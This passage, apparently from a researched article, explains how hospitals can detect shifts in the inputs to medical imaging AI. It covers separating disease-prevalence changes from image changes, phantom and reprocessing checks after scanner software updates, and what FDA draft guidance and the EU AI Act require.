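After an alarm, the method estimates from the model's scores how common the disease is among the new patients. Suppose the reference set has 10% positives and the estimate for the new batch is 30%. The method resamples the reference set to 30% positives and compares the features again. If the features no longer differ, the change in prevalence explains the earlier difference. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed. In that case, prevalence has also changed if the scores differed before the resampling but not after it.

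With 500 images, Roschewitz and colleagues correctly identified a change in prevalence 91% of the time and a change in the images 87% of the time, averaged over chest radiographs, mammograms and retinal photographs. (For mammograms they used 250 exams of four images each.) When both the share of women and the prevalence changed, they were correct 75% of the time.

The method can't identify why the images have changed, whether because of new scanners or a different mix of patients. The dates of equipment changes in the header can help identify the cause, as they did in Aberdeen. But monitoring the header alone would not be enough, as the authors told a reviewer, because it can't reveal a change in prevalence or in any property that nobody records.

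The same reviewer raised a harder objection. Without labels, a shift in the model's scores could mean that there is more disease or that the model performs badly on new data. Comparing features partly answers this. But the estimate of prevalence still comes from the model's own scores, so a scanner that distorts the scores also distorts the estimate. This is probably most troublesome when prevalence and the scanner change at once. The tests were fairly easy in this respect, because many changed the proportions of scanners already in the reference set. They also used large changes in prevalence. In breast screening, where about one exam in 100 shows cancer, a doubling of the rate would be serious but would barely move the overall distribution of scores.

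Another reviewer noted that the paper never tests whether knowing the type of change leads to a better correction. Even a rough idea of the type is useful for deferral, though. If the images have changed, the hospital should keep deferring until it has a new threshold, but if only the prevalence has changed, it can keep using the system while it rechecks the probabilities.

### Phantoms and reprocessed images

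The quickest check after an update uses no patients, only a phantom, which is a plastic test object that imitates how tissue absorbs X-rays. Physicists already use phantoms to check image quality. A service could image one, say, 20 times before an update and 20 times afterwards, and run both sets through the same general image network it uses for monitoring. The first 20 images show how much the network's features normally vary, so a clear jump in the second set means that the update has changed the images. The AI's own score for a phantom is less informative, because the AI was never trained to score phantoms.

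As with a visual comparison, a phantom that looks the same after an update doesn't prove that breasts will. If the machine keeps its raw detector data, the service could do better by processing the same exams with both the old and the new software. Any difference between an exam's two scores would then come from the processing alone. The service could include old exams with known cancers, which would avoid the shortage of cancers that delayed the new threshold in Aberdeen. However, this method tests only changes to the processing. If an update also changes the exposure, the old raw data won't reflect it.

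### What regulators ask for

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of AI medical devices should submit for approval. It covers much of what an input trigger needs. Under the draft, makers should list the compatible input devices and acquisition protocols in both the submission and the user labelling. They should also describe any quality-control criteria or algorithms for the input data, and explain how these fit the device's intended patients and settings.

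The draft's testing advice is close to the held-out design. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the developers should have no access to the test data. At least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. The draft also recommends reporting results separately for different patient groups, sites and data collection equipment, and for each operating point if users can choose between several. The maker of a mammography AI who followed this advice would have to report results by equipment, but "equipment" need not mean software version, so the tests could still miss the Aberdeen problem.

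For outputs, the draft says that the maker should explain how it chose its thresholds and whether it calibrated the output, and should give confidence intervals for all performance figures. These intervals describe uncertainty about the device's average accuracy, not how uncertain its output is for a particular exam. The labelling should explain any extra measures the product displays beside its answer, which would include a confidence score, and describe any performance monitoring tools that the hospital has to use itself.

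All of this guidance is nonbinding, and the draft has not been finalized. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finalizing it is among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets some related legal duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that require approval by an outside body. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data. A hospital that controls the input data must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A radiology department that updates its own scanners controls its input data in this way, so it has a legal as well as a clinical reason to find out which scanner software versions its AI supplier has tested.
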